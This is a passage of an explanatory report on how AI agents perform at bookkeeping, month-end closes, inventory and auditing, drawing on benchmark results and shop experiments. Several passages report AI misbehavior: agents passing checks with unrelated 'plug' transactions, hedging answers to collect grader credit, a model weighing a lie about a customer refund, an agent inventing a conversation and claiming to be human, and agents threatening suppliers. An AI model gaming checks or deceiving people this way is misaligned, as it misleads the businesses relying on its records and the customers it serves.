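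Newer models also misread scans. Tambi and colleagues gave ten agents 70 questions about an archive of 1,435 scanned U.S. Treasury publications. Each answer was a single figure, and the agents had to find the right file and page themselves. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, answered 65 percent correctly. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure. They affected 7 percent of answers on clear scans and 56 percent on very blurry ones. Agents may misread ordinary invoices less often, because the researchers' method of choosing questions favored faint figures.

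In one table, a faint 8 looked like a 6. Of 30 attempts, 16 gave $6,679,296,407.45 instead of $6,679,298,407.45, an error of $2,000. Three separate calculations from other figures in the table would have given the correct digit. A similar error in any of the manufacturer's invoices would make the balance sheet wrong.

In 30 failed replies, the agent checked the figure and its calculation pointed to the right answer, but it reported the printed number anyway. Agents also did worse on the seven questions where the printed figure was wrong, answering 24 percent correctly compared with 41 percent on the rest. The models in the ledger experiment did the opposite, making totals agree when they should have reported a conflict. In both cases, a bookkeeper would need to see the two conflicting figures and where each came from, which an agent leaves out when it returns a single number.

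## Closing a company's books

The jobs in a month-end close depend on one another. An accrual records a cost that the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. If the accrual for unpaid wages is wrong, the month's expenses, profit and comparison with the budget are wrong too. The models in the FinBalance test received every document they needed and answered in a single reply, whereas an agent that closes the books has to find the right files, use the accounting software and build on last month's balances.

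Models do better on individual bookkeeping tasks than on the month-end close. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests them with 101 questions in eight categories, including 13 on journal entries and 12 on the close. In April 2026, ERP News reported that models were more than 90 percent accurate at writing journal entries and sorting transactions into accounts, but much less accurate on complex work such as the close. In August, Grok 4.5 led 42 models with an overall score of 84.2 percent, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide, because one question changes the score for the close by eight points and DualEntry benefits if general-purpose models look unreliable.

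If an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting each journal entry right and its errors are independent, it has a 12 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20 right.

### The APEX-Accounting test

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), a larger test of the close, gave nine models 160 tasks set in 10 fictional companies at the end of a month. Each model attempted every task eight times. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, created the test.

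The agent receives a short request, such as one to reconcile two accounts and explain any discrepancy. The request usually doesn't name the files or explain the method. A typical task requires seven or eight files, which the agent has to find among the company's spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records. It has 91 tools, including code and accounting software, and can take up to 500 steps.

The experts wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each task, 13.7 on average. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that certain legal fees total $23,500. The main score is the average share of criteria that a model meets. Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4 percent, and its weakest area was schedules and accruals:

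| Task type | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Claude Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compare two records and explain or correct the differences | 61 | 59.4% |
| Data entry | Post transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | Compare results with a budget or an earlier period and explain the changes | 28 | 56.8% |
| Schedules and accruals | Build supporting tables and calculate the amounts to carry into the close | 45 | 51.0% |

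An AI judge grades the agent's final message without seeing the steps the agent took, so even in data-entry tasks, an agent that described a correct entry but never posted it could still earn the points.

Mercor and Ramp, which made the test, have a commercial interest in it. Mercor hires professionals to write tasks for training and testing AI models, a business its chief executive describes in Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Ramp has built an AI platform for accountants called Stack. A test that current models fail helps show why customers might need more training data or specialized software.

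### Many criteria met, few tasks finished

An accountant can't close the books with half of the answer, so Benchek and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model met every criterion on a single attempt (Pass@1), at least once in eight (Pass@8) and all eight times (Pass^8):

| Model | Criteria met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
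| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

The best Pass^8 score was 2.6 percent, or about four of the 160 tasks. On 93 of the tasks (58 percent), no model reached a full solution in any attempt.

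Pass^8 is a demanding measure. Suppose an agent solves a certain task 70 percent of the time. The chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts is

0.7^8 ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percent, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is above 99.9 percent. Someone who used this agent for the same task every month would expect it to fail two or three times in eight months.

Claude Fable 5 failed most tasks in all eight attempts and solved only 20 percent at least once. If it had a 9.5 percent chance on every task, it would have solved about 55 percent at least once. Its successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, and it was inconsistent even on those, solving about 32 tasks at least once but only about three every time. Running the agent again would help with some of those 32 tasks, if somebody could tell which answer was right, but not with the tasks it never solved.

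Errors by the AI judge probably make the agents look less consistent than they are. The judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1 percent of 1,687 criteria, which is accurate enough for calculating an average score. But it marked as unmet 21 (2.6 percent) of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met. If those errors occurred at random, a perfect answer to a task with 10 criteria, the median number, would receive full marks only 77 percent of the time. Eight perfect answers would all receive full marks only 13 percent of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge is more likely to misjudge ambiguous answers.

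### Harder than an ordinary close

Benchek and colleagues chose these tasks because models found them difficult. Leading models scored consistently high on the initial 599 candidate tasks. To make the differences between models visible, they ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on them and kept the 10 companies whose hardest 16 tasks produced the lowest scores. An agent would therefore probably meet more than 56 percent of the criteria on an ordinary month's work.

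Choosing tasks that three models had failed may also have put some models at a disadvantage. Newer versions of two of those three still ranked first and third, so the effect on the ranking was probably limited.

In other ways, the test is easier than real bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 candidate tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for missing information. Every remaining task has one defensible answer that the agent can find in the files. The test also leaves out tax, foreign currencies and groups of companies that combine their accounts.

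#### Newer models

Newer models score higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.8 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 at 61.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9, alongside Claude Fable 5's original 56.4.

Mercor has since revised the test. Its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the test now has 100 tasks and that the highest score is 71.5 percent. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks are different, the score averages four attempts instead of three, and the judge now penalizes hedged answers.

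Hedging can raise a score when the judge only checks whether the right figure appears somewhere in the answer. For example, an agent might write that an accrual is $12,400, or $14,100 if a late invoice counts. The agent earns the point if either figure is correct, but the accountant still doesn't know which to post. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavior in Mercor's test of bankers', consultants' and lawyers' work. Under a judge that penalized hedging, some older models lost more than 20 percentage points on Pass@1, while most newer ones lost nothing. The July report on accounting mentions no such penalty, so some of its scores may include credit for hedged answers.

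Mercor still concludes that agents cannot reliably close the books. The best agents meet most of the criteria but complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

#### Human accountants

A score of 56 percent would be easier to interpret with a human score for comparison. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. The accountants scored about 37 percent, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes.

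The same model scored only 54.5 percent on the full test, so small changes in how difficult or well defined a task is can greatly affect performance. Twenty perfect attempts also don't rule out a meaningful error rate, since an agent that succeeded 95 percent of the time would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding on all twenty.

To explain the accountants' low scores, Barton, who works for Mercor, notes that they had no colleagues to ask, that they did not know the company, and that missing a single number could make much of an answer wrong. The tasks also favored skills that models excel at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent.

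Other experts did far better on the original tasks. To check the answer key, Benchek and colleagues had independent experts solve 20 of them with only the request and the company's files. Their answers differed from the key on 3 of 276 criteria. The two groups solved different tasks and may have had different amounts of experience and time, so there is no single human score to compare with an agent's.

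### A reconciliation that matched but was wrong

One of the public sample tasks is about a law firm closing its books for December 2024. Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf, such as the fees of outside lawyers, and recover the money later. Until then, the client owes the firm that money, so it belongs in an asset account, which in this firm's books is account 1300, Client Cost Advances. If the firm records the payment as its own expense, its books overstate its expenses and leave out money it can recover.

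The agent had to compare the firm's list of client advances with account 1300 and check that each cost was in the right place. Benchek and colleagues published part of an attempt by Muse Spark 1.1, which went as follows:

1. The agent found the list of advances, the firm's rules for them and the ledger.
2. It compared the two balances. Both were $0.00, so they matched.
3. It made three more comparisons, involving $29,400.00 in client trust money, $47,587.09 in the billing system and a $45,000.00 settlement. These matched too.
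4. It found three transactions, worth $2,950 in total, with the wrong label.
5. It concluded that the labels were the only correction needed and that the ledger required no change in dollars, though it said some records kept elsewhere still needed review.

The main error was still in the books. For one case, the firm had recorded $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees in account 5000, an expense account, instead of account 1300. The two balances agreed because these fees were missing from both.

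The agent had retrieved the bills for these fees but did not open a document that set out which costs the firm could recover. Benchek and colleagues therefore classify the main failure as incomplete information gathering. The agent then made a reasoning error by taking the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

A reconciliation can only reveal differences between two records. To find a cost missing from both, the agent has to start from the bills and decide where each one belongs. Comparing more totals would not have helped unless one of them came from the bills.

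The answer met 11 of the task's 24 criteria (46 percent). Much of it was correct, but anyone who relied on it would have left the $23,500 in the wrong account. The share of criteria met is therefore a poor measure of how much of the work a reviewer can leave unchecked.

### Wrong judgements from the right files

Benchek and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Reasoning was the main problem for each of them:

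| Main cause | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 21 | 13 |
| Finding information | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning and self-correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Using tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 74 failures was mainly an arithmetic error, although the classification has a category for those. With code and spreadsheets available, the agents more often used the wrong basis for a calculation, filtered or combined data wrongly, or misread what a document allowed.

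In one case, a donor had restricted the use of $15,000. The organization needed the donor's written permission to release it, but Claude Fable 5 accepted a report from the program director instead. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of hotel room nights, but it first subtracted the rooms that were out of order, so its answer would be wrong even if it divided correctly.

In seven of the 74 attempts, the agent reached the right conclusion or figure and later dropped or contradicted it. Muse Spark, for example, divided costs correctly and then changed the weights. An accountant who reads only the final answer would not know that the agent had the right figure earlier.

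Different models sometimes made the same mistake. For example, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the company's total.

The sample contains only low-scoring attempts, so agents that narrowly miss a full solution may fail for different reasons. But newer models seem to have similar weaknesses in related work. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested 22 combinations of models and settings on 21 investment banking and private equity tasks, which take a professional 27 hours on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6 percent of the criteria. The models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence but did not act on it.

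#### What a larger budget or a different harness adds

A larger budget helps an agent that cannot afford to read the files. Benchek and colleagues tested five models with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 a task. Claude Fable 5 got only about 71,000 tokens for $1 and scored 11.8 percent, compared with 55.2 percent at $50. Muse Spark 1.1 got about 645,000 tokens for $1. It scored 47.2 percent with that budget and gained less than five points from the larger ones.

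The other three models gained between 3 and 12 points from the whole increase in the spending limit. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all of its gain as the limit rose from $1 to $5. With the $50 limit, Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per attempt and Muse Spark spent $5.25, but their scores were less than four points apart.

Within a given budget, agents tended to score lower on tasks where they spent more, or their scores had no clear relationship to spending. The extra spending probably did not cause the failures, because harder tasks take more work and are more likely to go wrong. An unusually expensive run may therefore be a reason to check the answer more carefully.

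Changing the harness made little difference to scores. The main results come from a simple loop in which the model calls tools until it finishes. Ramp's harness can also start sub-agents, and it blocks repeated tool calls and changes files one at a time. It raised the scores of eight models by an average of 1.2 points. Only Grok 4.5's improvement, from 40.8 to 48.3 percent, was statistically reliable.

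The harness mattered much more in the OOLONG test, where it gave the model tools and a way to handle thousands of records. In APEX-Accounting, both harnesses already provided code and other tools, and most errors were in accounting judgement.

Accounting software may still help. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the comparison did not cover Ramp's full product, which adds accounting instructions, memory and controls. They did not measure how much these additions help.

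### How errors carry into later months

APEX-Accounting covers one month-end at each company, so it does not measure how errors carry forward. In a real business, an agent may also follow its earlier entries when recording similar transactions, and so repeat a mistake.

Suppose a software company signs one new customer at the start of each month, and each pays $24,000 for a year's subscription. The company earns $2,000 of each payment per month. It should record the unearned part as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owes the customer the service. In January, the agent records the whole $24,000 as revenue, so revenue is $22,000 too high and the liability is $22,000 too low.

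If the agent treats every new customer the same way, the error in the liability grows:

| End of month | Liability too low by |
|---|---|
| January | $22,000 |
| February | $42,000 |
| March | $60,000 |
| June | $102,000 |
| December | $132,000 |

Every entry balances, and the company's cash agrees with the bank throughout the year. The mistake appears only if someone compares the liability with a schedule that lists each contract and its remaining months of service.

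Other errors shrink by themselves. If the agent makes this mistake only with the January customer, the liability is correct again by December, because the subscription has ended. But revenue is far too high in January and $2,000 too low in each later month. The year's total revenue is correct, so a year-end check would miss the error.

#### A year of real closes

Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested this kind of work in July 2025 with AccountingBench. They had models close the books month by month, using a year of data from a real software subscription company with millions of dollars in revenue. They compared the results with a certified public accountant's.

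After the first month, the strongest models' balances were "typically within 1 percent" of the accountant's, according to the researchers' account in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. But their errors carried forward, and the books became less accurate in later months.

The models are now more than a year old, and Penrose used only one company, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. But the test covered something that APEX-Accounting leaves out. Even the first month's result would not have been good enough for a reconciliation. A 1 percent discrepancy on a $2 million balance is $20,000, and an accountant would have to explain all of it before carrying the balance forward.

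#### Plugs that pass the check

Penrose required the models to pass checks before they could move on, and some models passed by using unrelated transactions as plugs to close gaps between totals. An accountant has to look for the cause of a gap, but if a check only requires the totals to agree, a model can pass it with any transaction of the right size.

Suppose the books show $300 more cash than the bank because nobody recorded a $300 refund to a customer. The agent marks an unpaid $300 software bill as paid. The cash balance now matches the bank's, but the refund is still unrecorded, and the books no longer show that the company owes the software supplier $300.

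The next month, the company pays the software bill and its bank balance falls by $300. The agent has already recorded that payment, so the gap returns. If the agent covers it with another unrelated bill, the original error carries over again. By the time someone investigates, the difference seems to come from a recent supplier payment, although it began with a customer refund months earlier.

A plug like this is harder to spot than an entry marked "adjustment", because it has a real supplier, a real bill and the right amount. Rechecking the total won't reveal it. The bookkeeper has to compare the payment's date and recipient in the ledger with those on the bank statement, which would show that the $300 went to a customer.

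## Stock counts and inventory records

A shop's inventory record lists how many units of each product the shop should have. A bookkeeper can check the shop's cash balance against a bank statement, but nobody outside the shop keeps a record of the goods on its shelves. The inventory record becomes wrong when nobody records that a customer stole something, a bottle broke, or a supplier sent 48 units instead of 60. It also becomes wrong when an employee miscounts a shelf. Someone has to count the goods to find these errors, because accounting software can't detect them. An entry for goods that never arrived balances like any other.

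### The stock identity

For any product over any period,

opening stock + received − sold − lost = closing stock

"Lost" covers theft, breakage and expired goods, and is the hardest figure to get right. Sales leave receipts and deliveries come with delivery notes, but a theft leaves no document. Shops therefore often calculate losses by counting the closing stock and subtracting it from the amount expected from the other figures. A mistake in any of those figures can then look like a loss. If an agent records 60 bottles received when only 48 arrived, the next count will be 12 short, as if someone had stolen them.

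Even a correct quantity makes the stock record wrong if the agent enters it on the wrong day. Suppose a shop opens on Monday with 50 bottles of juice, and customers want 15 a day. The agent orders 60 more that morning and immediately records them as received, although they arrive early on Friday. On Wednesday, two bottles break and nobody records the loss.

| Day | Arrived | Sold | Broken | Bottles left at closing | Agent's record |
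|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 15 | 0 | 35 | 95 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| Thursday | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Friday | 60 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 47 |

On Tuesday evening, the shop has 20 bottles left, and customers will want 30 over the next two days. The record shows 80, so the agent has no reason to look for a faster supplier. On Thursday, the shop sells its last three bottles and turns away 12 customers.

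The identity gives 50 + 60 − 63 − 2 = 45 bottles at the end of the week. A count on Friday evening would therefore find only the two broken bottles missing. The early entry made the record 60 bottles too high for four days, until the delivery arrived, and the only remaining sign of the error is Thursday's low sales.

If the delivery never arrives, the shop can't sell anything from the empty shelf, and the incorrect record stays at 62. So an agent that reorders when the record falls to 30 will never reorder.

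The agent can avoid this by recording ordered goods separately and adding them to stock only after someone has received and counted them. It needs both figures to decide how much to buy:

order = target stock − stock on hand − stock already on order

Without the last term, the agent would order the same goods again every day until the first delivery came.

### Orders mistaken for deliveries

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), AI agents ran a simulated vending machine. When they failed, it was usually because they assumed that stock they had ordered had already arrived.

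Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered products from suppliers by email, set prices and instructed a second agent to fill the machine from storage. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at cost.

| Operator | Average score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
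| A person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with less than it started with. The human score comes from a single attempt, so it doesn't measure how much people's results vary.

The typical failure began with an email that gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to restock the machine. The goods did not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to check again in the afternoon, but it often looked for a bigger problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead checked its storage once, before a delivery came, concluded that the supplier had kept the money, and sent legal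 threats every day.

Leaving goods in storage also caused waste. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products when the machine ran low, although it could have refilled the machine from storage.

A full memory does not explain these failures. Each agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after it reached that limit. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

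#### Newer models

Andon Labs now uses a harder test, in which each run lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including late and failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Models remain far below that. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Newer models do not always score higher. In Petersson's mid-2026 conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in the single-player test, ahead of the later Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

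An agent can reach a high balance without keeping honest records. Petersson showed a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. The model considered telling her the payment had gone through, because it would have more money if it didn't pay.

### Twenty machines and one warehouse

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger business in October. Each agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with 1,372 products to choose from and 40,000 yuan to start. Orders took about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each restocking visit to a machine cost 35 yuan.

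The researchers compared the agents with a program that follows fixed rules. It sets a stock target for each product from the past 30 days of sales, then subtracts current stock and incoming orders, as in the formula above. It restocks the machines once a week.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
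| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | – | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, while the other models lost to the program in every run. The agents were also less consistent than the program, whose result varied by about 1 percent when Shi and colleagues changed the simulated demand. Kimi K3's result varied by 46 percent between runs that started from the same conditions.

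The simulator kept an exact stock record that the agents could check at any time, so bad data does not explain the poor results. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days, even though the model often had suitable products in the warehouse.

In one run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and planned 49 transfers to its machines. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse did not have enough of the products Kimi tried to move. Between days 136 and 169 of another run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times. By the last order, the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of these products, which had sold nothing in that period, and Kimi bought 80 more.

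Agents sometimes repeated mistakes they had already corrected. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units remained. After the simulator rejected the transfers, the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it tried the same four transfers again.

Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common failures are. A shop could still avoid some of them by letting a rule-based program place routine orders and using the agent for work that such a program can't do, such as reading a supplier's email about a delay. The simulation leaves out theft and miscounts, which would make the agents' job harder.

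### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real goods. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

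The shop lost money. Several of the errors involved numbers:

- Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of these cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

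Claudius did better with stock levels, noticing when products ran low and ordering more. The task was small, since its instructions limited it to about 10 units of a product in the machine and 30 in storage, and people handled the goods.

Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes, lower prices and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a drink bought for $2.40 and priced at $3.00 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and for a while claimed to be a human who would deliver products in person.

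#### What changed in the second phase

By December 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, and a person had to approve its purchases.

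According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic.

Supervision by another agent helped less. Anthropic added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent and halved the number of free items. But it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. With a sales target of $15,000 and $2,649.20 in sales so far, it reported that $12,287.25 remained, when the correct figure was $12,350.80.

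Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for deals, so the separate effect of each change is unclear.

The shop also had to deal with theft, which the simulations left out. When an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius wanted to message the unidentified thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour. A simpler step would have corrected the inventory record: counting the items in the fridge and entering the missing goods.

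#### A café that ordered too much

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its manager. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026), the agent hired staff and managed inventory while people made the coffee. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reported that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, and repeatedly got the bread order wrong.

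In about two months, Gemini spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then replaced it with GPT-5.5. Results improved modestly, but Petersson cautioned that the two models faced different conditions, because Gemini had managed the café during the publicity around its opening.

### The Starbucks counting app

All these agents received their stock figures from software or from people, but Starbucks tried to automate the count itself. In September 2025, it introduced an app made by NomadGo in its North American cafés. Workers held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app used camera images and laser distance measurements to recognize and count milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. The app performed image recognition, though some reports called it an AI agent.

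In *Starbucks to deploy NomadGo's Inventory AI across North America*, Saha (2025) reported that Starbucks would deploy the app in more than 11,000 cafés and that NomadGo claimed it was 99 percent accurate. According to the trade publication Restaurant Dive, Starbucks' technology chief said that cafés now counted their stock eight times more often.

Ten café workers and managers soon told Reuters that the app often miscounted items, confused similar types of milk or missed them altogether, according to *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, the story as carried by iTiger. In a video Starbucks itself published, the app missed a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles beside it.

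Starbucks withdrew the app in May 2026, after nine months, and returned to counting by hand. The company explained that it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted", Cunningham reported for Reuters. Starbucks had said in February that the app improved the availability of products, but Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, that it "got less accurate over time". When it overcounted a product, he said, the store did not receive enough of it.

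These statements come from workers and companies, so they don't establish how often the app was wrong. But even a tool that recognizes each bottle correctly 99 percent of the time would count a shelf of 40 bottles perfectly only 67 percent of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

If the figure instead means that 99 percent of product counts are exact, a café with 100 products still gets one count wrong, on average, each time it takes stock.

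Counting more often corrects random mistakes, because each new count replaces the last, but it doesn't help if the app misses the same bottle every time. Confusing two products is also hard to spot. If the app mistakes three cartons of oat milk for soy milk, the oat count is three too low and the soy count is three too high, but the total is still right.

### Telling the two kinds of error apart

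The Starbucks app misread what was on the shelf, while the agents in Vending-Bench could get an accurate stock figure but treated goods on order as goods in storage. Either kind of error, in perception or in record-keeping, can make an inventory record wrong, and fixing one does not fix the other.

A shop can distinguish the app's counting errors from the agent's record-keeping errors with two comparisons. To check the count, an employee counts the shelf by hand right after the app does, before anyone sells or moves anything. Any difference comes from the app or the employee, and a second hand count usually shows which. To check the records, the shop starts from its last reliable count, adds the deliveries on the signed delivery notes and subtracts the sales at the till. If the agent's record doesn't match the result, the agent has left out an entry, entered one twice or put one on the wrong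 day. If both comparisons match but the shelf holds less than the record shows, theft and unrecorded breakage are the likely causes.

An agent that counts from photographs should also use code to total the items it lists, because *From Seeing to Reporting* found wrong totals even after perfect lists.

Better labels can reduce perception errors. The clothing chain Zara began putting radio tags on its stock more than a decade ago, and Rogelberg reports that this improved its inventory accuracy. A scanner can read these tags without a clear view of the item, and if each tag has its own number, software can avoid counting the same shirt twice. The tags can also confirm a delivery if the agent waits for the scan before adding the goods to stock.

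## Auditing accounts and searching logs

Auditors and security analysts look for errors in records that someone else made. As with the retailer's complaints, the rates that matter are the detection rate, which is the share of errors that the agent finds, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct records that it flags.

Accuracy, the share of all records that the agent judges correctly, combines missed errors and false alarms, and can make a useless agent look better than a good one. If a company has 1,000 expense claims and 20 are wrong, an agent that approves every claim is 98 percent accurate. An agent that finds 18 of the wrong claims but also flags 49 sound ones is only 94.9 percent accurate. However, an accountant who checks the 67 flagged claims will stop all but two of the wrong ones.

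### Errors planted in real accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured both rates on the accounts of 43 large US companies. Each case consists of a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. Panda kept one sound version of each company's accounts and made others by changing a single figure, usually by between 0.5 and 20 percent. In some of the changed versions, the net income on the income statement no longer matched that on the cash flow statement.

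Fourteen models judged 105 of these cases, 43 sound and 62 with an error. The prompt listed common relationships to check and told the models to ignore small rounding differences.

| Model | Errors found | Sound accounts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 66% |
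| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 59% |

The seven models in the last row flagged all 105 sets of accounts. They caught every planted error, but an auditor who used them would still have to check every set. Llama 4 Maverick had the same accuracy, 59 percent, but it missed 21 of the 62 errors and correctly passed 21 of the 43 sound accounts.

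Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score, but 43 sound accounts are too few to rule out false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 8.2 percent. At that rate, an audit firm that checked 1,000 sets of accounts, 10 of them wrong, would get about 81 false alarms. The score is also a poor guide to later versions, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every sound account under the same prompt.

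### Why sound accounts looked wrong

In most of the false alarms, the arithmetic was correct. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for the 41 sound accounts that it flagged, and in 39 of them the model had found a real difference between the figures it was given. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then compared this with total current assets of $35.0 billion. It reported the $16.8 billion gap as an error, but that amount was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statements left out.

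The prompt probably made this worse, because its checklist described subtotals as if the visible lines were complete. Panda wrote another version with a warning about missing lines but has not compared the models on it. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two other styles of prompt, so the checklist may not be the only cause. The table is therefore a poor guide to which model is best at auditing, but it does show that a model can add correctly and still be useless as a checker if it treats the visible lines as complete.

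A company can avoid some of these false alarms by giving the agent the full list of accounts instead of a summary, or by stating which lines the summary omits.

Some of the planted errors were also too easy to spot. Changing $532 million by half a percent gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes pointed to the odd decimals in its explanation. When Panda rounded the planted figures, the model still raised no false alarms, but its detection rate fell from 100 percent to 79 percent, which is the better estimate for real accounts.

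### What a program can check

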